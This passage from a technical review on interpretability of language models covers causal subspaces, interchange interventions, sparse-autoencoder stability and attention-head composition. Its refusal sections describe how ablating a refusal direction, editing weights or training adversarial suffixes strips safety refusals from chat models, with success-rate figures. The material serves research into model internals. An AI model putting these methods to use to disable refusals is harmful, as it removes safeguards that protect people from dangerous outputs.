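Random subspaces are also an easy control to beat, because they weren't found by a search. A stricter control repeats the search where there is nothing to find. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) includes a direction fitted to the contrast between two sets of harmless recordings, as well as random directions. Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on a randomly initialised model. The method reached an IIA of up to 69%, only slightly above the 66% that always giving the most common answer would score.

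### About 70 dimensions for a task

The 73-dimensional subspace of Llama-3-8B mentioned earlier in connection with noise comes from *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, by Tang, Jiang and colleagues. The paper's main experiment is a patching test. Each prompt gives 12 examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a query for the model to answer. Shuffling the answers in the examples hides the relation and lowers accuracy. At layer 30, near the end of the model, the researchers replaced the activation at the query's last token in the shuffled prompt with the one from the intact prompt.

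| What is patched | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 0% |
| The whole activation | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| The 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |

The intact prompt scores 66.0%. In a related experiment, patching in the learned subspace from a prompt about a different relation made the model follow that relation 58.8% of the time, compared with 2.3% for random subspaces of the same dimension, 3.3% for subspaces fitted to unrelated tasks, and 2.5% for no patch. These are good controls, and they show that a small share of the stream carries most of the recoverable effect. The rest of the stream can also have an effect. Adding only what 12 examples change outside the subspace to prompts with no examples brought accuracy to 58%, compared with about 66% for the change inside it.

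Tang and colleagues got the number 73 by computing the covariance between the activations and a matrix representing the correct outputs, then keeping enough singular directions to account for 98% of the sum of its squared singular values. The count ranged only from 61 to 74 as they varied the amount of data and the number of examples, but they say that it depends on the threshold. It measures how many directions the covariance is spread across. Since they didn't choose it from a curve of dimension against effect, a smaller subspace might recover just as much accuracy.

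The subspace may also hold more than the task. The experiment used 34 relations, whose mean activations differ along at most 33 dimensions, so a subspace of 61 or more probably includes differences within a relation. These could be differences between individual answers, since in at least some of the experiments the outputs in the covariance were the model's own output vectors for the correct words. The main patching test can't show whether the subspace carries the task or the answer, because the intact and shuffled prompts contain the same question and copying either one would work. A better test would patch from a prompt about the capital of France into one about Japan. The model should answer "Tokyo" if the subspace carries the task and "Paris" if it carries the answer.

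### Refusal as a single direction

The best-known claim of a minimal dimension concerns refusal, the tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each layer and each token position after the request, they subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless requests from the mean on 128 harmful ones. Using 32 further requests of each kind, they chose the one difference that best removed refusal when ablated and induced it when added, while changing little else.

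Ablating this direction reduced refusals on 100 new harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga. The researchers also removed the direction permanently by editing the weights, and measured how often harmful requests then succeeded on a set of 159:

| Model | Before the edit | After, usual system prompt | After, no system prompt |
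|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |

The Llama-2 system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines. With this prompt, Llama-2 70B still refused almost every request after the direction was removed, so refusal does not always require the direction.

The word "single" also needs care. The ablation removes one direction at every layer and every token position. A difference between two means is always one direction, so this method could not have found a second. By the theorem behind LEACE, deleting that difference at one layer and token position makes harmful and harmless requests linearly indistinguishable there, at least for the requests used to compute it. The experiments show that one direction is enough to steer refusal in most of these settings, but not whether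 other directions would work too.

### What a cone of refusal directions shows

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that many other directions do. They used gradient descent to search for directions that make the model answer harmful requests when ablated, make it refuse harmless ones when added, and leave its answers to harmless requests unchanged when ablated. The loss term for the last requirement seems to help. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the difference in means lowered the TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while ablating the direction found by gradient descent lowered it to 51.4.

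They then extended the search to cones. A cone with perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to b_N as its edges contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it.

In two dimensions, the cone is a quarter of the plane. It excludes combinations with negative coefficients because they would counteract refusal. The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They report refusal cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested, although the worst directions became much less effective as the dimension grew. Larger models supported cones with more dimensions.

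The smallest subspace that steers refusal has dimension one even when the cone has five dimensions, because each direction in the cone works alone. The cone's dimension is the maximum number of perpendicular alternatives, unlike the other quantities, which are minimums.

A cone also doesn't show that the model reads five directions. Suppose later components respond only to g = (b₁ + … + b₅)/√5. Every unit vector in the cone has a component of at least 1/√5, or 0.45, along g, so adding enough of any of them will induce refusal. Ablation is a stricter test, because if the refusal signal lies along g, ablating b₁ alone removes only a fifth of it. But a trained direction can have a larger effect if it includes a component along which the activation is large for unrelated reasons, because ablating the trained direction then also pushes the activation along g. This works the same way as combining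 a disconnected direction with a dormant one.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, gives some reason to suspect that part of the cone is like this. It fitted cones to recorded activations and ran no interventions during the search. By dimension three, the smallest difference between harmful and harmless requests along the sampled directions was close to zero in all three models. The two studies differ in more than the search method, so the comparison is only suggestive.

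Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one refusal direction can change how strongly a perpendicular one appears in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. They therefore looked for representationally independent directions. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either leaves the cosine between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. They found several, each weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together removed more refusal, and ablating four or more removed more than ablating the difference in means.

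This is better evidence for several mechanisms than the cone is, since five copies of one mechanism should not add up in this way. The researchers also showed that some inputs move an independent direction. Suffixes trained to suppress it and obtain a harmful answer succeeded on 36% of requests. But trained suffixes are weak evidence about what happens on ordinary requests. The training targets for the new directions are a further limitation, because the researchers generated them by ablating or adding the original difference in means, so every new direction was trained to reproduce the effects of the old one.

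### Whether all refusals share a dimension

The number of dimensions needed may depend on the kind of refusal. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) define a behaviour's steering dimension as the number of dimensions at which control levels off, for both adding and ablating. They tested subspaces of 1, 2, 3 and 5 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. One dimension was enough for refusals of harmful requests, but even five were not enough for refusals in general, which include cases where an instruction tells the model to decline everything. Ablation did little in Llama at any size, and the larger ablations in Qwen made the text incoherent.

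The researchers conclude that general refusal has a richer geometry. Their result shows that these particular subspaces failed, but another five-dimensional subspace might work, because they derived the ones they tested from summaries of activation differences instead of searching for subspaces that had an effect. They also took the activations from different positions. For harmful requests, they used the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. For general refusal, they used the end of a completed response, where activations may reflect having refused more than deciding to refuse. The paper doesn't describe a comparison with random subspaces, which would help explain the incoherent text.

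In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete questions and of requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosines of 0.4–0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. Many of the directions were computed by subtracting the same mean for harmless requests, which would tend to make them look more alike than they are. Yet adding any of them produced almost the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, and they differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced.

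With the safety direction ablated, the models still refused 30–50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. But ablating a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal reduced refusal broadly across categories and models. One dimension may therefore be enough to control many kinds of refusal, even if models refuse for several reasons. Directions that control behavior similarly can also have different effects inside the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares two directions that turn wrong answers into refusals equally well. One moves the activations towards those of natural refusals, while the other produces activations dominated by the words that open a refusal.

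## Stability across inputs, prompts and repeated fits

Researchers who call a subspace "stable" may mean any of four things, each of which needs its own measurement. They may mean that fitting on new data gives the same subspace, that a fixed subspace keeps its effect on new prompts, that refitting with a different random seed gives the same subspace, or that the subspace persists from one layer to the next.

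| Kind of stability | What stays the same | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery from new data | Model and method | Overlap between subspaces fitted to different prompts | Random subspaces, and two fits to separate samples of the same prompts |
| Transfer to new prompts | Model and subspace | IIA or ablation effect for each type of prompt | The same test with no patch or a random subspace |
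| Repeatability | Model, data and method | Overlap between fits that differ only in their random seed | Random subspaces |
| Persistence across layers | Model and prompts | Effect of the same subspace at a later layer | A subspace fitted at that layer |

Overlap here means the average squared cosine of the principal angles between two subspaces. The overlap expected by chance is the larger subspace's dimension divided by the stream's. In GPT-2 small, this is 0.001 for two single directions but 0.26 for two 200-dimensional subspaces. If two fits to separate samples of the same prompts overlap by only 0.5, then an overlap of 0.5 between fits to different kinds of prompt is not evidence that the model treats those prompts differently.

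### Different data, different directions

Two datasets can lead to unrelated directions even when one direction would work for both. Suppose a model stores a binary variable y as (y, 0) for questions and (0, y) for statements, and a later component reads the sum of the two coordinates. The difference in means between y = 1 and y = 0 is (1, 0) for questions and (0, 1) for statements, so the two directions have a cosine of 0. But patching along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), works for both. If the base is a question with y = 0 and the source is a statement with y = 1, the patch turns (0, 0) into (0.5, 0.5), and the sum becomes 1, matching the source's y. Patching along (1, 0) would change nothing, because the base and source are both 0 in the first coordinate.

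Recovery can therefore fail even when transfer succeeds. In a milder case, the directions that Joad and colleagues computed for different kinds of refusal were only moderately similar but had nearly the same effect on how often the models refused.

A direction that works well on average can also fail to transfer. Most of the evidence concerns steering vectors, which researchers add to the residual stream to push a model towards some behaviour. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) reports that their effect varied greatly from input to input. The vectors often carried over to new settings, but for several behaviours they failed after reasonable changes to the prompt. In 2025, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues computed vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven types worked on average but often had the opposite of the intended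 effect on individual inputs, and vectors from different prompt types often pointed in different directions. Steering worked better when the activation differences used to compute a vector pointed in similar directions, so researchers can check for likely problems before using the vector.

The effect of removing a direction can also depend on the surrounding text. After Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-2 70B, the model still refused almost every harmful request when given its usual system prompt, but not when it had no system prompt.

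### Separating the inputs on which a swap works

An IIA of 70% could mean that a swap is somewhat unreliable on all inputs, or that it works perfectly on some and fails on the rest. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases with a graph. Each input that the model answers correctly is a node, and an edge joins two inputs if swapping succeeds in both directions. The graph's density is the fraction of possible edges present. It can't exceed the IIA on the same pairs, because an edge requires two successes. A greedy search then looks for a large group of inputs, or bucket, with a density of at least 98%, and a classifier learns to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

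They first tried this on GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to compute "(p and q) or r", where each letter stands for a comparison between two input tokens. At one site, a direction fitted to the final answer had an IIA of about 0.78. The search found a bucket of mostly inputs where "p and q" is false, so the answer depends only on r. This suggests that the direction holds r rather than the answer. The score is consistent with this, since a direction that held only r would match the predictions for the answer 81% of the time if each comparison is true half the time and the pairs are random.

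The second experiment used a language model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, and prompts with ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Li and colleagues swapped the whole activation at the last token after layer 15, so the experiment tests the hypothesis at that site but doesn't test a particular subspace. The graph's density was 24% among 512 prompts. The swaps worked well for questions about the first three statements and the last one, and poorly for the six in between.

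| How new inputs were chosen | IIA | Density |
|---|---|---|
| By position: first three or last | 90% | 81% |
| By a classifier that reads the model's activations | 98% | 97% |

Swaps will succeed within a bucket of inputs that was found by searching for successful swaps, so the evidence comes from the new inputs that the classifiers picked out, on which the swaps also worked. But a classifier can raise both its accuracy and the swaps' success rate by accepting fewer inputs, so its accuracy needs to be reported with the share of inputs it accepts.

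A high IIA within a bucket can also be uninformative. In the third experiment, Li and colleagues searched for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that holds the language spoken in a city. They used a variant of DAS that rewards changing the language and penalises changes to other facts, such as the continent. The subspace had an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out data, but about 98% within a bucket of English-speaking cities and within another of Spanish-speaking ones. The cities in each of these buckets share a language, so a swap should leave the answer unchanged, and a patch that did nothing would score close to 100%. Li and colleagues recognise that the subspace fails between languages and conclude that it does not represent language in general. However, the 98% is not evidence that it represents language even within the buckets, since that would require pairs whose languages differ. The bucket for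 the first and last statements meets this requirement, because it mixes four positions and most swaps within it should change the answer.

### Different causal models for different inputs

If one algorithm describes a network only on some inputs, another may describe it on the rest. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) assigns each input to one of several causal models. The paper measures a combination's faithfulness by its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and its strength by the share of inputs assigned to a model that specifies intermediate steps. Any input can be assigned to a trivial model, which specifies only that the network computes the answer, but this lowers the combination's strength.

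In one study, GPT-2 small was fine-tuned to evaluate logical expressions with two variables, an "and" or an "or", and up to three negations, which gives 64 possible inputs. At layer 10, no single causal model covered more than about half of the inputs with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, but two of the combinations of causal models covered 75% and 88%. When the required IIA fell to 80%, every model covered all the inputs, alone or combined, so that threshold couldn't distinguish between the hypotheses.

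This evidence for input-dependent computation is weaker than it appears from the percentages. The algorithm assigned inputs to models based on which swaps had succeeded, and the reported coverage is for those same inputs. With more models to choose from, coverage is likely to increase somewhat even if the network does the same thing every time. A rule that predicted the assignment for new inputs, like the classifiers in the bucketing study, would be more convincing.

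### Persistence across layers

The same study fine-tuned another copy of GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and fitted subspaces at each of the 12 layers. Up to layer 4, DAS could find each number separately. Between layers 5 and 11, the third number alone and the sum of the first two fitted better than the alternatives, but neither fitted perfectly. By layer 11, DAS could find only the total.

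A subspace for the total had perfect IIA at every layer, including the early layers where the network had apparently not yet added any of the numbers. This is possible because a subspace that holds all three numbers also determines their total. DAS fitted a new subspace at each layer, so the perfect scores do not show that one variable, or one subspace, persisted across layers. To test that, we would need to take the subspace fitted at one layer and patch it at another.

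We should expect a subspace to persist somewhat across layers, because components add to the residual stream instead of overwriting it. But it only needs to persist from the component that writes it to the component that reads it. In GPT-2 small, heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position signal and three name mover heads in layers 9 and 10 read it, so the signal's absence at layer 3 would not count against the subspace. Neither would a weaker patching effect after layer 9, because two of the three name movers are in layer 9 and a patch made after that layer can't affect them.

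### Circuits traced one prompt at a time

Most circuit studies average over many prompts, which can hide differences between them. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt. When a head attends from one token to another, their method projects the output of every earlier component onto the singular directions of the head's QK product. It then removes the most influential projections until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed projections are the signals that caused the head to attend there. The method then traces the sources of those signals in the same way.

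In one study, researchers built 3,000 prompts for indirect object identification, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. For each prompt that a model answered correctly, they listed which component sent a signal to which attention head, and along which singular direction. They then grouped circuits with similar lists.

| Model | How the circuits grouped |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Two clear groups, one for each name order |
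| Pythia-160M | Many small groups, mostly by wording |
| Gemma-2 2B | No clean grouping by either |

In GPT-2 small, head 5.9 received nearly the same signals in both orders, but the name mover 9.9 did not. Its query-side signals, at the end of the sentence, had a negative cosine between the two orders, and its key-side signals, at the names, had a cosine near zero. Franco and colleagues conclude that the head does the same job with different inputs. According to descriptions generated by a language model, it detects the second item of a pair in one order and relies on more general cues about sentence structure in the other. The researchers acknowledge that these descriptions are only suggestive. The cosines also compare only one representative prompt from each group.

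The negative cosine between the signals for the two name orders is not evidence of two mechanisms, because a single direction could also produce it. The repeated name comes second in one order and first in the other, so the two orders correspond to the two values of the position signal. If one direction holds the position signal, with a positive value for one order and a negative value for the other, the signals along it will have a cosine of −1.

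The grouping is better evidence because the lists don't depend on a signal's sign. But it is not decisive, because a signal is listed only if it is influential enough. Suppose the component along a direction is 8 for one name order and 2 for the other. The direction carries the variable in both cases but may appear in only one of the circuits. A change of sign can't explain the near-zero cosine on the key side, so some of the difference is probably real.

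The swap test by Makelov and colleagues supports a shared direction more directly. Each swap went from one name order to the other, and a single direction was usually enough to change the answer, so a direction can transfer between prompts whose traced circuits differ.

The same method gave similar results in mGPT, a multilingual model, where circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts used many of the same components. The circuits grouped first by name order and then, less cleanly, by language. If we compared only the lists of heads, we would miss this difference in what the heads receive.

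### Fitting again with a new seed

Refitting on the same model and data with a new random seed tests the fitting method more than the model. The largest such comparisons use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several SAEs on the middle layer of each of ten language models. They counted a feature as shared if another run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. In GPT-2, 46.6% of all features were shared, but only 5.5% of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage were. In Pythia-6.9B, the figures were 62.4% and 4.0%.

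The cause is a single direction with very high variance. A few tokens have extremely large activations, so the first principal component (PC1) accounts for 97% of the variance in GPT-2 and 96% in Pythia-6.9B. An SAE can reconstruct this direction from many different sets of features. In three dimensions, for example, (1, 0, 0) is the sum of (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0), but also of (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87). Each feature in one pair has a cosine of only about 0.25 with each feature in the other. Within a pair, the parts outside PC1 cancel. Removing one feature undoes this cancellation and leaves a large error, which makes that feature look important.

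In the example, different runs find different subspaces. The two pairs span planes that share only the line along (1, 0, 0). The overlap between these planes is 0.5, which is below the chance level of 0.67 in three dimensions, even though both planes contain the signal perfectly.

To test this in real models, Delisle and Tan compared the subspaces spanned by the features most aligned with PC1 from each run. The table shows four of the models. The last column, which can be calculated from the previous two, rescales the overlap so that 0 is chance and 1 means identical subspaces.

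| Model | Dimensions (of the stream's total) | Overlap | Chance | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 455 of 768 | 0.683 | 0.592 | 0.22 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 713 of 2,048 | 0.591 | 0.350 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 114 of 4,096 | 0.274 | 0.029 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 141 of 3,584 | 0.358 | 0.041 | 0.33 |

The overlap of 0.274 in Pythia-6.9B is a stronger result than the 0.683 in GPT-2 because it is further above chance. In GPT-2, the two subspaces each have 455 of 768 dimensions, so they must share at least 142, and the overlap expected by chance is 0.592. The GPT-2 score is only 1.2 times that level. In Pythia-6.9B, the subspaces each have 114 of 4,096 dimensions and need not share any, and the score is more than nine times the chance level.

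The selected features also differ between GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. The cutoff for alignment with PC1 would admit about 13% of random directions. It admitted about 15% of the active features in GPT-2 but only about 1% in Pythia-6.9B. Because the GPT-2 rate is close to the rate for random directions, many of the features selected there are probably ordinary.

"Stronger" here means only that chance explains less of the score. After rescaling, Pythia-6.9B's score is only slightly higher than GPT-2's, and neither is close to 1. Both scores are far outside the range for random subspaces, whose scores at these sizes would almost never differ from chance by more than 0.003. But every SAE for a given model learns from the same activations, so a shared preference for high-variance directions could account for some of the overlap. PC1 alone can't explain the result in Pythia-6.9B, since one shared direction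 out of 114 adds at most 0.009, but other high-variance directions might. Comparing equally large sets of ordinary features from different runs would show whether this group is unusual.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that each SAE training run finds different axes within a shared subspace. The researchers trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but some features reappeared in almost none. These unstable features had a lower effective dimension than the stable ones, roughly 450–500 compared with about 620. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one run worked almost as well on another run.

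The classifier's success is good evidence that the unstable features lie in a similar region each time, but not that the subspace is exactly the same. Random subspaces with 450–500 dimensions would already overlap by about 0.6. Removing unstable features did little harm, even when four of them were removed for every stable one. This is compatible with Delisle and Tan's finding that the most important features were the least stable, because those features made up only about 1% of the dictionary.

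Changing how the SAEs were trained removed much of the instability. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the size of the coefficients in GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, and reconstruction quality barely changed. Taking PC1 out of the activations before training had a similar effect in the affected models. The language models were unchanged, so this instability came from SAE training.

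### When instability is a fact about the model

A mechanism may be real but operate only under certain conditions. For example, a model might use a statement's position to find an answer near the ends of a list, but use something else in the middle. A subspace for position would then fail on the middle statements even if it were correct, because the model does not use position there. Requiring every subspace to work on every prompt would reject such mechanisms.

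Subspaces fitted to different prompts may differ because the model behaves differently on those prompts. Two fits to the same prompts in the same model can't differ for that reason. They differ because the search is unreliable, or because several subspaces pass its test equally well. We should therefore first measure how much the result varies between seeds and between samples of the same prompts, then check whether it varies more between types of prompt.

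The objection can also rescue any failed hypothesis if we restrict the hypothesis to the inputs on which it happened to succeed. To prevent this, we can specify in advance a rule for which inputs the mechanism covers, then test it on new inputs with swaps that should change the answer. We should also report the share of inputs covered. The result is stronger if we can find what the model uses on the other inputs. In the experiment with ten statements, the rule about the first three and the last meets most of these requirements, but the failed swaps in the middle show only that position alone does not determine the answer there.

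The position signal in GPT-2 small never changes value within one name order, so we can't fit a direction to each order and compare the two directions. We can instead fit a direction to pairs of opposite orders within each of the 15 wordings, then compare the overlap between wordings with the overlap between repeated fits to the same wording. If the overlap between wordings is much lower, but each direction still works on the other wordings, the difference probably lies in how the model writes the signal, not in how the name movers read it.

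## Communication channels read from the weights

Most of the subspaces discussed so far came from activations, so they depend on the prompts that researchers chose. The weights are the same for every prompt, so without running the model, we can multiply two heads' matrices to find out whether the earlier head can write along a direction that the later head responds to.

### How one head can affect another

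Consider an earlier head, the writer, and a later head, the reader. Let W be the writer's OV product. At position i the writer adds Wuᵢ to the stream, where uᵢ is the attention-weighted average of the vectors it read. Let S be the reader's QK product, so its attention score for position j, as seen from position i, is xᵢᵀSxⱼ. If we split each stream vector into the writer's contribution and the rest, xᵢ = rᵢ + Wuᵢ, the score becomes

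xᵢᵀSxⱼ = rᵢᵀSrⱼ + (Wuᵢ)ᵀSrⱼ + rᵢᵀSWuⱼ + (Wuᵢ)ᵀSWuⱼ.

The term (Wuᵢ)ᵀSrⱼ is the writer's effect on the reader's query, which depends on SᵀW. The term rᵢᵀSWuⱼ is its effect on the reader's key, which depends on SW. The last term depends on both routes, and Wang proves that its normalised size cannot exceed that of either route. The writer can also change what the reader copies. If M is the reader's OV product, the reader moves Mxⱼ, which includes MWuⱼ.

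Elhage and colleagues call these three routes query, key and value composition. Each has an example in GPT-2 small:

| Composition | Product | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Query | SᵀW | An S-inhibition head changes where a name mover attends |
| Key | SW | A previous-token head marks each position with the token before it, and an induction head uses the mark to decide where to attend |
| Value | MW | A duplicate-token head's signal is part of what an S-inhibition head copies |

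Their composition score measures the size of the product relative to the sizes of its factors. If R is the reader's matrix for the route in question (Sᵀ, S or M), the score is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotating a head's internal 64-dimensional space leaves all these products unchanged, so it does not affect the score.

For example, in a two-dimensional stream, suppose the writer turns (1, 0) into 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and ignores everything else. Suppose the reader's QK product has one part, with query direction (1, 0), key direction (0, 1) and strength 3. Then

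W = [1.2 0; 1.6 0] and S = [0 3; 0 0],

with semicolons between rows. The only non-zero entry of SW is 4.8, so the key score is 4.8 / (3 × 2) = 0.8. The only non-zero entry of SᵀW is 3.6, so the query score is 0.6. These are the cosines between the writer's output direction and the reader's two input directions, and the strengths cancel. If the reader's OV product responds only to (0.8, −0.6), the value score is 0.

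Real heads have up to 64 parts. The singular value decomposition then gives

C² = Σ pₖqₗ cos² θₖₗ,

where θₖₗ is the angle between the reader's k-th input direction and the writer's l-th output direction. The weight pₖ is the share of the reader's total squared strength in its k-th direction, and qₗ is the same for the writer.

### Splitting heads into components

Elhage and colleagues introduced the score for small attention-only models, where it was high between previous-token heads and induction heads. Merullo and colleagues found it too noisy to interpret in GPT-2 small, where heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random ones.

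The formula for C² suggests why. Suppose a writer and a reader in GPT-2 small each have 64 directions of equal strength. One of the writer's directions is identical to one of the reader's, and the rest are random. C² then averages about 0.0015, only 16% above the 0.0013 expected by chance, because the perfect match is just one of 4,096 pairs of directions. If we keep only the writer's matching direction, C² rises to 1/64, which is 12 times the chance level.

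Merullo and colleagues did this for real heads. They split each writer's OV product into rank-one components and calculated a score for each. Component 2 of head 8.6 (written 8.6.2, counting from zero in order of strength) had a query score with the name mover 9.9 that was five standard deviations above the average for the head's 64 components. The largest of 64 draws from a normal distribution is usually between two and three standard deviations above the mean, so 8.6.2 is a clear outlier. The other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant component each. For value composition, two components of the duplicate-token head 3.0 stood out.

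To test whether the model uses these components, the researchers set one singular value to zero and ran the edited model. They measured an inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first occurrence of the repeated name. Removing the top-scoring component of a single S-inhibition head usually lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%, but the edit had little effect for head 7.3.

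A further experiment kept only one component in each S-inhibition head. Keeping the component with the highest composition score reduced the inhibition score from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping the one with the largest singular value reduced it to 0.04. The direction that matters for inhibition is therefore different from the one a head writes most strongly, and finding the channel required looking at the name mover as well as the S-inhibition heads.

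The researchers also replaced a head's whole output with a multiple of one component's output direction. Changing the multiple could shift head 9.9's attention away from either the first or the second name. The replacement vector came from the weights and contained nothing from the sentence, so the component must carry a signal about position. Random heads and other components did not have this effect. Patching the channel between matched sentences reduced the logit gap by 97.5% and changed the answer as predicted 35% of the time. The gradient direction that Makelov and colleagues found did somewhat better, at 111.5% and 45.1%.

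Earlier activation experiments had shown which heads to examine, so these results did not come from the weights alone. Merullo and colleagues also tried a search that relied less on the known circuit. They started from component 7.9.6 and looked for the highest-scoring heads before and after it. Many of these heads belonged to the known circuit, though the researchers judged this by eye.

### Three dimensions for position in a list

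A single direction can distinguish two names. To study longer lists, Merullo and colleagues designed a task called Laundry List, in which one sentence names several objects to buy and the next names all but one of them in a different order. The model must supply the missing object. GPT-2 small gets worse at this as the list grows, and it tends to choose the last object.

Scaling one inhibition component could move head 9.9's attention only to the first or last object. The researchers therefore varied three components together, one from each of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, over a grid of values. Different regions of this three-dimensional space directed head 9.9 to different objects. Each added object took up a new wedge of the space, and at around nine or ten objects the wedges became small and began to break up.

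They then set the three components to the region for the correct object. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four.

The gain from this intervention shows that a position signal in this subspace can direct the model's answer. It does not mean the model has become better at finding the correct answer itself, because the intervention depends on knowing where that answer is. Merullo and colleagues suggest that long lists are hard because the regions become too crowded. Crowding may be part of the explanation, but the unmodified model already fails 36% of the time with three objects, when the regions are still large. The researchers attribute these failures to the model not using the space well.

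The researchers also did not show that a model needs exactly three dimensions to represent position in a list. They got three by using one component per head and leaving out head 7.3, partly because its component mattered least and partly because three dimensions are easier to plot.

### Channels that are too wide to isolate

Merullo and colleagues looked for a key-composition channel from the previous-token head 4.11 to the induction head 5.5, but no component stood out. The two heads may still communicate through many directions, none of which dominates. An induction head uses the identity of the token before each position, and GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible tokens, so the signal may not fit in a few directions.

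A measure of the whole overlap is better suited to such a channel. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compare the 64-dimensional subspace to which a writer can write with the 64-dimensional subspace that a reader's query, key or value matrix reads. The projection kernel is the sum of the squared cosines of their principal angles:

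PK = cos² θ₁ + … + cos² θ₆₄.

This measure ranges from 0 to 64. If two subspaces share exactly five dimensions and are otherwise perpendicular, it is 5. For random subspaces in GPT-2 small, it averages 64²/768, or about 5.3. The 20 strongest key-side links by this measure include several from previous-token heads, such as 4.11, to induction heads. In Wang's calculations with the ordinary composition score, 4.11 is also the strongest key-side writer into each of five induction heads.

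The projection kernel is less suited to narrow channels. Merullo and colleagues found that two components connect head 3.0 to the S-inhibition heads through value composition, but two matching directions can add at most 2 to the kernel's sum, which is already 5.3 by chance. Only one of the 20 strongest value-side links by projection kernel was between heads with known roles, and it was a different pair (10.0 and 11.3).

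### Whether to count strength

The projection kernel ignores singular values, so a direction that a head barely responds to counts as much as its strongest one. Yamagiwa and colleagues argue that the composition score gives too much weight to a few strong directions. They also found that common ways of preprocessing the weights change the score substantially.

They compared the two measures by ranking all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small. They then checked whether the top pairs contained heads from a set of 36 with known roles, mostly in indirect object identification. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

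| Measure | Query | Key | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |

Since 36 of the 144 heads count as correct, a random ranking would score roughly 0.25. The composition score does hardly better than that, which agrees with what Merullo and colleagues found before splitting the matrices. The projection kernel also did better on average in two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. But the test only checks whether high-scoring pairs contain heads with known roles, not whether the two heads in a pair communicate, so a measure could score lower for finding real connections that nobody has studied.

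Keeping the singular values also helps discount directions that cannot affect attention. A head's key matrix may read a direction that its query matrix never matches, and the singular value for that direction in the QK product is then close to zero. Wang points out that the composition score correctly ignores such a direction, whereas a measure based on the key matrix alone counts it in full.

### A census of connections

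Wang extends the composition score to MLP neurons and the embedding and output matrices, and calls the result the coupling coefficient. For two neurons, it is the absolute cosine similarity between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads.

Its square, C², is the strength-weighted overlap mentioned earlier, whose chance level is exactly 1/d. This follows from the formula for C², because each cos² θₖₗ averages 1/d under a random rotation and the weights pₖqₗ add up to 1. The singular values affect only how much C² varies around that average:

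Var(C²) = 2(Σpₖ² − 1/d)(Σqₗ² − 1/d) / ((d − 1)(d + 2)).

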